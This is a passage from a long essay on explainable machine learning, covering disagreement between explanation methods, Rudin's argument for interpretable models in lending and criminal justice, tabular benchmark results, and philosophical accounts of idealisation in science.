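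Comparisons between models can also depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps changed between an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, the early and late heatmaps overlapped more for InceptionV3 than for DenseNet201 (0.78 versus 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match), but with Grad-CAM++ they overlapped less (0.64 versus 0.69). The third network had the lowest overlap with both methods. Elangovan and Ting warn that a developer could report only the method that makes its network look stable, and they want regulators to require developers to name the method.

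### Whether agreement shows that an explanation is accurate

If disagreement does not prove error, agreement might still be evidence of accuracy. Scientists often reason this way. When several instruments that are prone to different faults give the same reading, it is unlikely that all of them are wrong in the same way. The philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this idea to explanation methods. They propose two criteria, and each has two parts:

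- Explanatory robustness: different methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same model or prediction, and different explanations of different ones.
- Explanation method robustness: each method, taken by itself, gives similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different cases.

Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish the second criterion, that different cases get different explanations, before they compare methods, because several methods can agree on the same wrong explanation. Checking this criterion reveals some of those agreements. For example, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly about the applicant with all three features, but both give her the same numbers under the simpler loan formula as under the lender's own. Schuster and Boge accept exceptions, since two different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation,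 and a looser version of their criterion requires only that such matches be unlikely.

Methods that share assumptions can share errors. LIME and Kernel SHAP have a correlation of 0.90 on photographs, but this is weaker evidence that they are accurate than agreement between independent methods would be. Both remove the same patches of the image, run the network on what is left and fit a linear model to the results. They differ only in how they weight the altered images. If the network behaves oddly on pictures with missing patches, both explanations will reflect that.

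The same problem affects agreement between models. Thackshanaramana averaged the rank correlations among four models' explanations of a case and checked whether a fifth model's explanation agreed. The fifth agreed 89% of the time when the average was above 0.7 and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. Agreement among models is therefore a useful guide to what another model would show, although the study chose the cut-offs from the same data. But it does not show that the explanations are true of the world. If all five models had learned to detect a side marker on an X-ray, their explanations would agree about the marker.

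Schuster and Boge acknowledge that they have no evidence yet on how closely meeting their criteria correlates with being correct, but they hold that an explanation that fails the criteria cannot count as reliable. This seems too strict unless "the same goal" means the same precise question. Their own examples of goals are broad, such as explaining one decision or explaining a whole system. The figures 3, 3, 2 and 1.5, 1.5, 2 both explain one decision, and both are exact, yet they disagree.

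Agreement between methods is better evidence when the methods would have disagreed if the model had been different. For example, a feature's pure and full effects differ by a sum of interactions, so if they agree, the feature either has no interactions for that input or has interactions that cancel out. When methods that handle interactions and correlated features differently all give the same numbers, this suggests that the model behaves simply near that input and that a short list of numbers can describe it well there.

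### A user who sees only one explanation

Most people affected by a model receive only one explanation, so they never find out whether methods disagree. Research on disagreement shows that another standard method might well have put a different feature first, though it does not show that the explanation they received is false. A loan applicant who is told that home ownership was the main factor therefore learns little about the lender's model without also knowing which method produced the explanation, what baseline it used and how it treated correlated features. The lender usually makes those choices, and the applicant cannot tell whether it made them to suit itself.

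Even with those details, she may learn little unless she knows something more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures an explanation by how much the user learns about the model from it. If she can assume only that the model is differentiable (it has a gradient everywhere), neither a gradient nor a counterfactual is informative by this measure. Both become informative if she can also assume that the model is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only a model that is already simple can have useful local explanations for every input.

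If the lender's applicant receives only the Shapley values, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, she might conclude that keeping her home matters more for the loan than keeping her job. With a second explanation giving the figures 3, 3 and 2, she would see that the order depends on the question being asked. But both explanations describe only her score, so she couldn't learn from either that she would lose the loan if she lost her job but not if she lost her home.

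## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Anyone who could read the lender's formula could work out, without a list of attributions, which losses would lead the lender to refuse the applicant's loan. Rudin's positive case for interpretable models rests on advantages like this, and it does not depend on her claim that post hoc explanations must be wrong.

A lender using a black-box model could give every refused applicant a verified sufficient reason for the refusal. Every explanation would be true, but a regulator who wanted to know how the lender treats people in general would have to piece the rule together from thousands of separate reasons. With an interpretable model, the regulator can read the rule itself. There is also no need to check whether the explanation is faithful, because it is the calculation that produced the decision.

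### Checking a model and adding to it

Readable models are easier to correct. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls a project, started in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the 1880s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could discuss the logistic regression with the team. Their comments exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

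This is one project, described by someone who worked on it. Post hoc explanations can also expose faults in data, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts. But attributions are less dependable for finding a shortcut that nobody suspects, as the experiments with planted hospital tags showed. In a short regression, an engineer can inspect every term, including those she had no reason to doubt.

A readable model is also easier to combine with facts that are not in the database. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to consider it themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who wrongly believes that the score already accounts for the seriousness of the charge will give that factor too little weight. A judge using a short points-based score could see that it was missing.

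Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 factors and that typing errors seem to be common. If staff got each entry wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

The real difference may be smaller. Rudin and her coauthors later counted 26 questions behind the violence score, which would make the figure 23%. Many errors would barely change a score that draws on dozens of answers, while a wrong number of prior offences could reverse the prediction of a model that uses only three facts. A black box with three inputs would have just as few typing errors, so this is mainly an argument for using fewer inputs. Readability helps after a mistake, because a defendant who knows that her prior offences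 decided the prediction knows which entry to check.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known evidence on accuracy is her short rule list for predicting arrest within two years, which runs in full:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
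4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced the list from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, the county that ProPublica studied. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without trying them, and it found the provably best list for these data in under a minute.

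On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The list uses age, prior offenses and sex, and it is free. It treats young men differently from young women, which some people will think unfair, but they can see the rule and object to it.

However, the comparison with COMPAS is a weak test of whether complexity improves predictions. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it seems to be a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. The comparison therefore shows that courts gain little or no accuracy from using a secret model. On complexity, Rudin cites other studies that found standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate across several definitions of reoffending.

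### The 2018 FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, held a competition in explainable machine learning. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Their model uses a small model to score each group of related features, such as those about delinquency, and another small model to combine the scores.

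*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares it with six other models on the competition's data, which have 23 features. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random borrower who defaults than to a random borrower who repays. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and in its curved version the boundary need not be straight.

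| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.727 | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model (the readable entry) | 0.738 | 0.806 |

Each figure varies by about 0.02 between test sets, so the readable model's lead may be due to chance. But the complex models showed no sign of being better. Even smaller models came close. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy after eight seconds of computing, and an additive model with 11 features reached 72.3% after three seconds.

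The models in the table also relied on different features. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the external risk estimate, the boosted trees' error rose by 18% and the logistic regression's by only 2%. The logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit that people were using, a feature the two-layer model hardly relied on.

### Why accurate simple models often exist

Rudin's explanation for such results is that many different models often predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. With so many models to choose from, Rudin argues, at least one is likely to be interpretable.

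Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, put this argument into mathematical form. For a class of models F, let L̂(f) be the average error of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model with the lowest such error. The Rashomon set contains every model f in F for which

L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

where θ is the extra error that the user will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

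The argument concerns a smaller class of simple models within F, such as points scores within the class of all linear models. It assumes that every good model in F has a simple model within a small distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. It also assumes that slightly different outputs mean only slightly different errors, so models close to a very good model are good too. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ are packed into the Rashomon set, each ball contains at least one simple model, and these models are all different because the balls do not overlap. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls that fit inside it, and a larger set can fit more balls.

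Another theorem concerns the accuracy that the simple class can reach. If at least one simple model comes within γ of the best model in F on new data, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f*) + γ + b √( log(1/ε) / 2n )

where f̂₁ is the simple model with the lowest training error, L(f*) is the lowest error that any model in F achieves on new data, b is the largest possible loss on one case, and n is the number of training cases. If there are 10,000 cases and each prediction is simply right or wrong, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points at 95% probability.

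To show how a large Rashomon set helps, Semenova and colleagues imagine drawing the simple models at random from a class of 100,000. If 1% of the class is good, 526 simple models are enough for the bound to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% is good, 5,156 are needed. They acknowledge that this is artificial, because nobody chooses a class of simple models at random.

These results show that accurate simple models are likely under certain conditions, but they do not guarantee a readable model for any particular task. The theorem about accuracy depends on an assumption about errors on new data that, as Semenova and colleagues point out, nobody can check. A "simple" model here is one from a smaller class, and people may still be unable to read it. If the tolerance θ is one percentage point, a lender that makes 100,000 decisions could make 1,000 more mistakes and still be using a model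 from the Rashomon set.

The theory suggests that if several very different kinds of model predict about equally well, as they did on the FICO data, the Rashomon set is probably large and worth searching for an interpretable model.

### Noise and the cost of simplicity

Near-ties between models are common when outcomes are partly random. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains this by how analysts choose models. Randomness in outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. A complex model then tends to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts who notice this switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best. That share is called the Rashomon ratio, and the paper proves directly that adding noise to the features raises it for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty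 on large weights.

Noise also explains why a simple model that copies a black box poorly can still be a good replacement for it. The lender and its global surrogate disagree only about applicants with an income and a clean record but no home. Suppose approval counts as a prediction of repayment, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If everyone in the disputed group repays, the lender's rule is 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the surrogate. If 60% repay, its advantage falls to 2.5 points, and if half repay, the two are equally accurate.

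Rudin and colleagues also argue, more generally, that approximating an already chosen model usually involves a trade-off between simplicity and fit, while learning from noisy outcomes need not. A replacement only has to predict outcomes as well as the black box does, whereas an explanation has to match the black box itself.

### The accuracy gap on tabular data

Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems". *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that is the most useful recent check of this claim. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables of data. They excluded datasets whose outcomes follow from a fixed formula, which removed the noise-free problems on which Rudin expects complex models to do better.

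TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system also used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win about 91% of their comparisons, and TabArena fixes an untuned random forest at 1,000 points. Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much. The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a second measure, improvability, which does capture the size of the gap. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the given method's error, averaged over the datasets.

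*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 methods as of the end of October 2026. The main interpretable entry is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each feature and adds up the values. The strongest entries are tabular foundation models. These neural networks are trained in advance on a very large number of other tables, usually artificial ones, and make predictions for a new table from its labelled examples without further training.

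| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM, tuned | additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, untuned | many trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | linear | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM about 70% of the time, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it about 98%. The improvability figure means, for instance, that if an EBM ranks 10% of pairs of cases in the wrong order, the best method would typically misrank about 8%. The gap between CatBoost and the EBM is much smaller for classification (98 points) than for predicting quantities (371 points), and most high-stakes decisions in this dispute involve classification.

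On tabular data in general, the best black boxes are now clearly more accurate than a leading readable model. This counts against any broad claim that complexity brings no benefit. It is weaker evidence about reoffending or loan default, because an average over 51 datasets can hide tasks on which all methods tie. The ranking also omits the optimised sparse trees and points scores that Rudin recommends. TabArena covers only data for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, while a lender has to predict how future borrowers will behave.

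The new models' lead may be smaller in such conditions. Cheng and colleagues' foundation model beats CatBoost by 247 points on TabArena's classification tasks but by only 50 on BeyondArena's, which include larger datasets and tests on later periods or unfamiliar groups.

The accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models varies widely by dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) compares them on seven datasets, using a version of the F1 score. The better of a logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best black box by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.19 on another. Interactions between features are one cause of large gaps. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. For example, no additive formula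 reproduces the lender's scores, although one reproduced its decisions.

### Models that are only partly readable

Some researchers now try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making its last step readable. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, build a new linear model for each case. Their method uses a foundation model to pick out similar past cases, then adjusts a linear formula for the whole dataset to fit them. The adjusted formula makes the prediction, so its coefficients show exactly how each feature contributed to the score. In 386 classification tests, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model it used, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

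The readable part of the model in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) is a set of weights that show how much each past case counted towards the prediction. On 55 datasets, the model's three versions averaged 82.8% to 82.9% accuracy, within 0.12 percentage points of a black-box counterpart.

In both designs, a neural network selects the past cases that resemble the new one, and how it does so remains hidden. Eisenberg and colleagues say that their coefficients do not show how the features affected the choice of similar cases. A refused applicant could read the formula that the lender applied to her but not find out why it differed from her neighbour's. The lender would need a post hoc explanation to tell her.

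### Medical images and text

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Some medical images are different, because whether a patient with a given scan will fall ill can be quite uncertain. But noise alone would not produce a readable model for scans, because the packing argument also requires every good complex model to have a simple one close to it. No short rule list about individual pixels comes close to a good image classifier. The same problem arises for a rule list about individual words when the meaning of a text depends on how the words fit together.

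For images, Rudin proposes a different standard of readability. People often explain how they classify a picture by pointing to its parts and comparing them with familiar examples, and prototype networks imitate this. During training, the network selects patches of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and learns a measure of similarity between patches. Given a new picture, it finds the patches most similar to each prototype and scores each class by a weighted sum of these similarities.

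Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks her collaborators derived them from. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), also describes networks that use case-based reasoning as equally accurate. Both accounts come from advocates of the approach, and neither shows that prototype networks match today's best systems for reading scans.

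It is also unclear how much a viewer learns from the prototypes. The explanation is faithful to the step in which the network adds up the similarities, but the similarity measure itself comes from a deep network. A person who sees two sparrow throats side by side will assume that the network matched them by colour or markings, when it may have responded to the lighting or the blur of the background. Rudin's own objection to saliency maps therefore applies here to some extent. Researchers can usefully test for this by changing the colour of the throat and checking whether the similarity falls, but that test is itself post hoc.

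### The cost of building readable models, and who benefits

Interpretable models can take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list or points score is computationally hard in the worst case, and someone who knows the field has to decide which features and constraints make sense. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical points score by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers, before her team's algorithm helped him. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed for very compact models took significantly longer to train. For classification, no method was consistently best, so an analyst may have to try several.

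Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model does. The computing has also become easier. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note that finding the whole Rashomon set still takes immense time and memory even for small decision trees, but their algorithm recovers almost all of it with a tiny fraction of both. An expert can then choose, from equally accurate trees, one that makes sense to her or treats two groups more equally.

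In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models with different algorithms and found that equally accurate ones could contradict each other about the patterns in the data. Models that used very few features could miss patterns and be unfair to small groups. An interpretable model shows how it makes predictions, but the patterns it uses may not reflect the world accurately, and a doctor who sees only one clear curve may believe it too readily.

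People also may not make better decisions with a readable model, even if it is accurate and clear. The engineers in New York were helping to develop a model and had time to study it. A judge with a few minutes per case might notice that a points score leaves out the current charge, give the charge too much weight, and end up less accurate than the score alone. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give people readable and opaque models that are equally accurate and compare their decisions, especially in cases where the model is wrong. Rudin's evidence is mostly about the accuracy of the models themselves, so it gives stronger support to her claim that courts and lenders could switch with little loss of accuracy than to a claim that their decisions would improve.

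### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She offers both partly because an incomplete or unfaithful explanation may satisfy a right to an explanation.

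The ban would be easiest to apply in a case like COMPAS, where a published three-rule list already performs as well, and harder where nobody has yet found an interpretable model that does. A company has little reason to look for a model that would force its product off the market, and a failed search does not show that no such model exists. Regulators would also have to decide what "the same level" means. If an EBM ranks 10% of pairs wrongly and a foundation model 8%, regulators who required the EBM to fully match the black box would allow the black box, while those who accepted a two-point gap would forbid it.

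Companies object that they earn money from secret models and that secrecy stops people from gaming them. Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, though she admits that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work. She replies to the worry about gaming that a well-designed score should improve only when the person's real prospects do. If a lender gave points for a phone contract, applicants could buy contracts without becoming more likely to repay, and the flaw would be the choice of feature. This reply is weaker when a feature predicts repayment only while nobody knows it counts.

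The reporting rule avoids most of these problems because it does not require anyone to prove that a good readable model is impossible. Its weakness is that a company could compare its model with a badly tuned readable one. Rudin complains that researchers often tune rival methods badly to make their own look better, and Rudin and colleagues note that CART, a tree-building method from 1984 that is still widely taught, rarely finds trees as good as those from modern algorithms. A regulator could reduce the problem by naming acceptable methods and having an independent party run the comparison on data the company has not seen. Publishing the gap in accuracy would then let courts, hospitals and lenders judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability, and would also supply the evidence that a ban needs.

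By 2024, Rudin and colleagues had come to favour interpretable models by default where outcomes are noisy and such models have done well on similar problems. They allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs an explanation, or where building an interpretable model is impractical. The first exception is risky if the only evidence of accuracy comes from test images, as the COVID-19 networks that relied on side markers showed. The last covers much work with images and text, where people will still depend on post hoc explanations that are only approximately true.

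## How science uses deliberate falsehoods

Defenders of post hoc explanations point out that science also uses deliberate falsehoods to explain things. How much this helps their case depends on which falsehoods scientists accept and why.

### Abstraction, approximation and idealisation

A railway map that leaves out the streets is an abstraction. It is incomplete, but nothing on it has to be false. Danne (2018), in *Idealizations in Science and Interventionist Causation*, describes an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, a map that shows San Francisco's stations evenly spaced along a straight line. This map is an idealisation because it misrepresents the city, and the distortion makes it easy for passengers to use.

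Approximation is different again. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, defines an approximation as an inexact description of the thing under study. He reserves "idealisation" for cases that bring in a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. His example is a body that falls from rest through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the air's resistance, its speed after time t is

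v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall is short, the first term is nearly the whole answer, so v ≈ gt. With k at 0.01 per second, this is 0.5% too high after one second, 5% after ten and 58% after a hundred. Here v ≈ gt is an approximation of the real body's velocity. A physicist is idealising if they instead imagine a body falling in a vacuum, where v = gt holds exactly, and use it to describe the real one.

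The distinction matters because the imaginary system may not behave as expected. As a ball of radius 1 stretches into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But an infinitely long ellipsoid of this kind is a cylinder of radius 1, which has a ratio of 2. So 2.36 is a good approximation for long ellipsoids, while the cylinder is a poor idealisation of them because its ratio is about 15% too low.

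Norton sets no general limit on how inexact a description may be. He notes that a 10% error may be good in one context and far too large in another. Whether one system can stand in for another also depends on which property we are studying. A clay brick is a good substitute for a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but a bad one if we want to know how they float.

### Three reasons to distort

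*Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarises the three kinds of idealisation that the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). The kinds differ in why scientists introduce distortions and whether they expect to remove them later.

In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify because the accurate problem is too hard to solve. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance but had no vacuum, so he studied the least resistant medium available and assumed the results would be much the same. A Galilean idealisation is no longer justified once better mathematics or faster computers can handle the accurate version. *Deidealization* argues that even then, modellers can seldom just reverse the simplification and may have to reformulate the model.

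In minimalist idealisation, a model includes only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. One explanation of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide. Molecules do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't affect the relation. Because the model is meant to explain the law, scientists have no reason to add the collisions when faster computers become available.

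In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several models that contradict each other, because no single model serves every purpose. A more precise model, for instance, tends to be less general. The US National Weather Service uses three inconsistent models because it gets its most accurate forecasts that way.

Rohwer and Rice think the list is incomplete. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised to show how natural selection acting on individuals could lead animals to hold back in fights. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, at a cost C that is larger than V, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If p is the share of hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

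p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. If an injury costs five times what the resource is worth, the population settles at 20% hawks. The model assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and random pairing, and it does not describe any actual species. It shows that restraint could have evolved in this way, which is a weaker claim than that it did.

### Strevens's rule and the ideal gas law

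In a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Michael Strevens, whose account Weisberg counts as minimalist, allows a model to distort only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target". In his view, the true part of an idealised model describes the factors that make a difference to the target, and the false part shows which factors do not, for example by setting them to zero.

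The standard illustration is the ideal gas law. For one mole of gas, a fixed number of molecules, it states that

PV = RT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. The usual derivation treats molecules as points that take up no room and exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here b allows for the molecules' size and a for their attraction. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 litre²·atm and b about 0.0427 litres. At 273 K, the freezing point of water, the two equations give these pressures:

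| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal gas law is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 litres | 1.000 atm | 0.995 atm | 0.5% |
| 0.5 litres | 44.8 atm | 34.6 atm | 29% |

In the large container, the molecules' size raises the pressure by about 0.2% and their attraction lowers it by about 0.7%. Neither effect matters to a student who asks why the pressure rises when the gas warms, so Strevens's rule permits the idealisation for her question. In the small container, attraction alone lowers the pressure by 14 atm, so an explanation of that pressure has to mention it. The gas there is also close to condensing, which the ideal gas law cannot describe.

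Physicists also know in advance where the law will fail. They can write the pressure as a series,

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

in which B comes from the forces between pairs of molecules, C from triplets, and so on. With the van der Waals constants, B is about −0.118 litres for carbon dioxide at 273 K. The first correction, B/V, is therefore −0.005 at 22.4 litres and −0.24 at half a litre. The van der Waals equation is itself only approximate, so these figures are estimates, but they are good enough to tell a user when to stop relying on the simpler law.

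A close match in pressure does not by itself prove that the neglected factors have no effect. At 1,000 K in the half-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by only 0.6%. Yet by the van der Waals equation, the molecules' size adds about 15 atm and their attraction removes about 14. The ideal gas law ignores both effects, but its pressure is nearly right because they almost cancel.

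### Distorting causes that matter

Strevens's rule would exclude many models that biologists value. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that scientists may distort even difference-makers if doing so exposes the causal pattern they want to understand. A causal pattern, in her sense, is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how changing one thing changes another.

Her book on idealisation discusses food sharing among vampire bats. A vampire bat must feed every night, and when one fails to find blood, another may regurgitate part of its meal for it. Biologists have used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain why natural selection has not eliminated this sharing. In any one round of this game, each player gains by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

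Suppose that in each round two bats can feed each other, and that a bat loses 1 unit by giving a meal and gains 3 by receiving one. Two bats that share until the other refuses gain 2 units each per round, or 20 over ten rounds. A bat that always refuses gets 3 units from such a partner in the first round and nothing after that, so a bat does better by reciprocating when most others do.

The model gets from these payoffs to evolution by treating the bats as if they reproduced asexually and were infinite in number, so that how far a strategy spreads depends only on its success. In a finite population, chance also affects which traits spread, which biologists call genetic drift. If half the parents carry a trait that brings no advantage, and each offspring copies a randomly chosen parent, the trait's share in a population of ten will typically shift by about 16 percentage points in one generation.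 The shift is about 0.05 points in a population of a million and zero in an infinite one.

Drift may well have affected how common food sharing became. If so, assuming an infinite population distorts a difference-maker and breaks Strevens's rule. Potochnik still accepts the assumption when the aim is to understand what natural selection contributed, provided that drift did not overwhelm selection, but she rejects it when the aim is to understand drift. In general, she accepts a false assumption when its departure from the truth is insignificant, given the assumption's role in the model and the model's purpose.

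This makes the standard depend on the question, which worries some critics. *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that some traits are only side effects of other traits. A model that treats such a trait as an adaptation would lead to misunderstanding, however clear the pattern it displays. Potochnik can partly answer this, because she requires the pattern to be present in the phenomenon. But the payoffs in the game cannot establish that real bats follow the pattern. Biologists have to find out whether bats stop feeding partners that refused them, and whether they mainly feed relatives, which would point to a different pattern.

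### The Dutch nitrogen model

Sullivan contrasts the ideal gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM used to calculate how nitrogen pollution spreads. By her account, the model saved computation by counting nitrogen from roads only within 5 km of the source, but it counted nitrogen from farms at much greater distances. The institute later removed the cut-off because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

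Suppose, for example, that a road and a farm each deposit 100 tonnes of nitrogen, and 40 tonnes of the road's nitrogen land within 5 km. The model would count 40 tonnes for the road and 100 for the farm, so it would put the farm's share at 71% instead of the true 50%.

The cut-off would be harmless for estimating how much nitrogen a particular road deposits on a nature reserve 2 km away. It is not acceptable when people use the model to divide responsibility between farms and roads, because the pollution it leaves out is part of the comparison. That use fails both Strevens's rule and Potochnik's criterion. In Weisberg's terms, the cut-off was a Galilean idealisation, and the saving in computer time gave farmers no reason to accept the result.

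### Whether the falsehoods themselves help

Philosophers who agree that the ideal gas law is useful still disagree about whether its false assumptions contribute to understanding. Doyle, Egan and colleagues say the law is arguably the main point of dispute in the debate over how truth relates to understanding.

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that good models help because of their inaccuracy. She borrows an example from Potochnik about water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity, which greatly simplifies the equations. The simplified version shows why drops of very different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that even a calculation that included every detail of the tap and the liquid would not show us that gravity is irrelevant or that the result applies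 to other liquids.

Potochnik thinks we need idealisations because the world is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin objects that this explanation makes them sound like crutches. She compares models to calculus, which scientists value for what it lets them work out and don't plan to give up.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that only the true parts of a model contribute to understanding and that the falsehoods are merely convenient. They argue that the gas law's assumption that molecules don't interact makes the calculation easier and draws attention to the fact that interactions hardly matter. But physicists can learn the same fact without the falsehood from the series above, whose correction terms shrink towards zero as the volume grows. In their view, the false assumption leads to the right conclusion only because it agrees with the accurate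 calculation. If the terms had stayed large, the same assumption would have wrongly suggested that interactions were irrelevant.

A defender of idealisation could answer that drawing attention to the right thing itself contributes to knowledge. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that errors and prejudices can grab attention just as well. They also imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence leads these people to a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with any value as knowledge.

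Sullivan and Khalifa make a similar case about the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agent occupy a grid, and each moves to the nearest free space if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid ends up segregated. The model ignores moving costs, racist laws and discrimination in lending. Later models that used survey data on people's actual preferences confirmed that such preferences contribute to segregation. Sullivan and Khalifa argue that without such evidence, we would have no reason to think Schelling had found a cause of segregation in any real city.

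Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, responds that their view makes scientific practice hard to explain. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available, and they keep using game theory to explain cooperation when they could add details of how organisms inherit their traits. Those details would make an account of one species more accurate but obscure a pattern that extends from bacteria to governments. In her view, the assumption helps because it is false, since a true one would bring the details back.

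Sullivan and Khalifa can explain the same habit as a matter of convenience. They distinguish understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon, since a model can be easy to understand and completely wrong about the world, and they suggest that people who praise falsehoods confuse the two. But they allow that scientists may be unable to learn anything from a model they cannot follow, and they claim only to have shifted the burden of proof. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* brings their view even closer to Elgin's by arguing that her position is best read as giving falsehoods only instrumental value.

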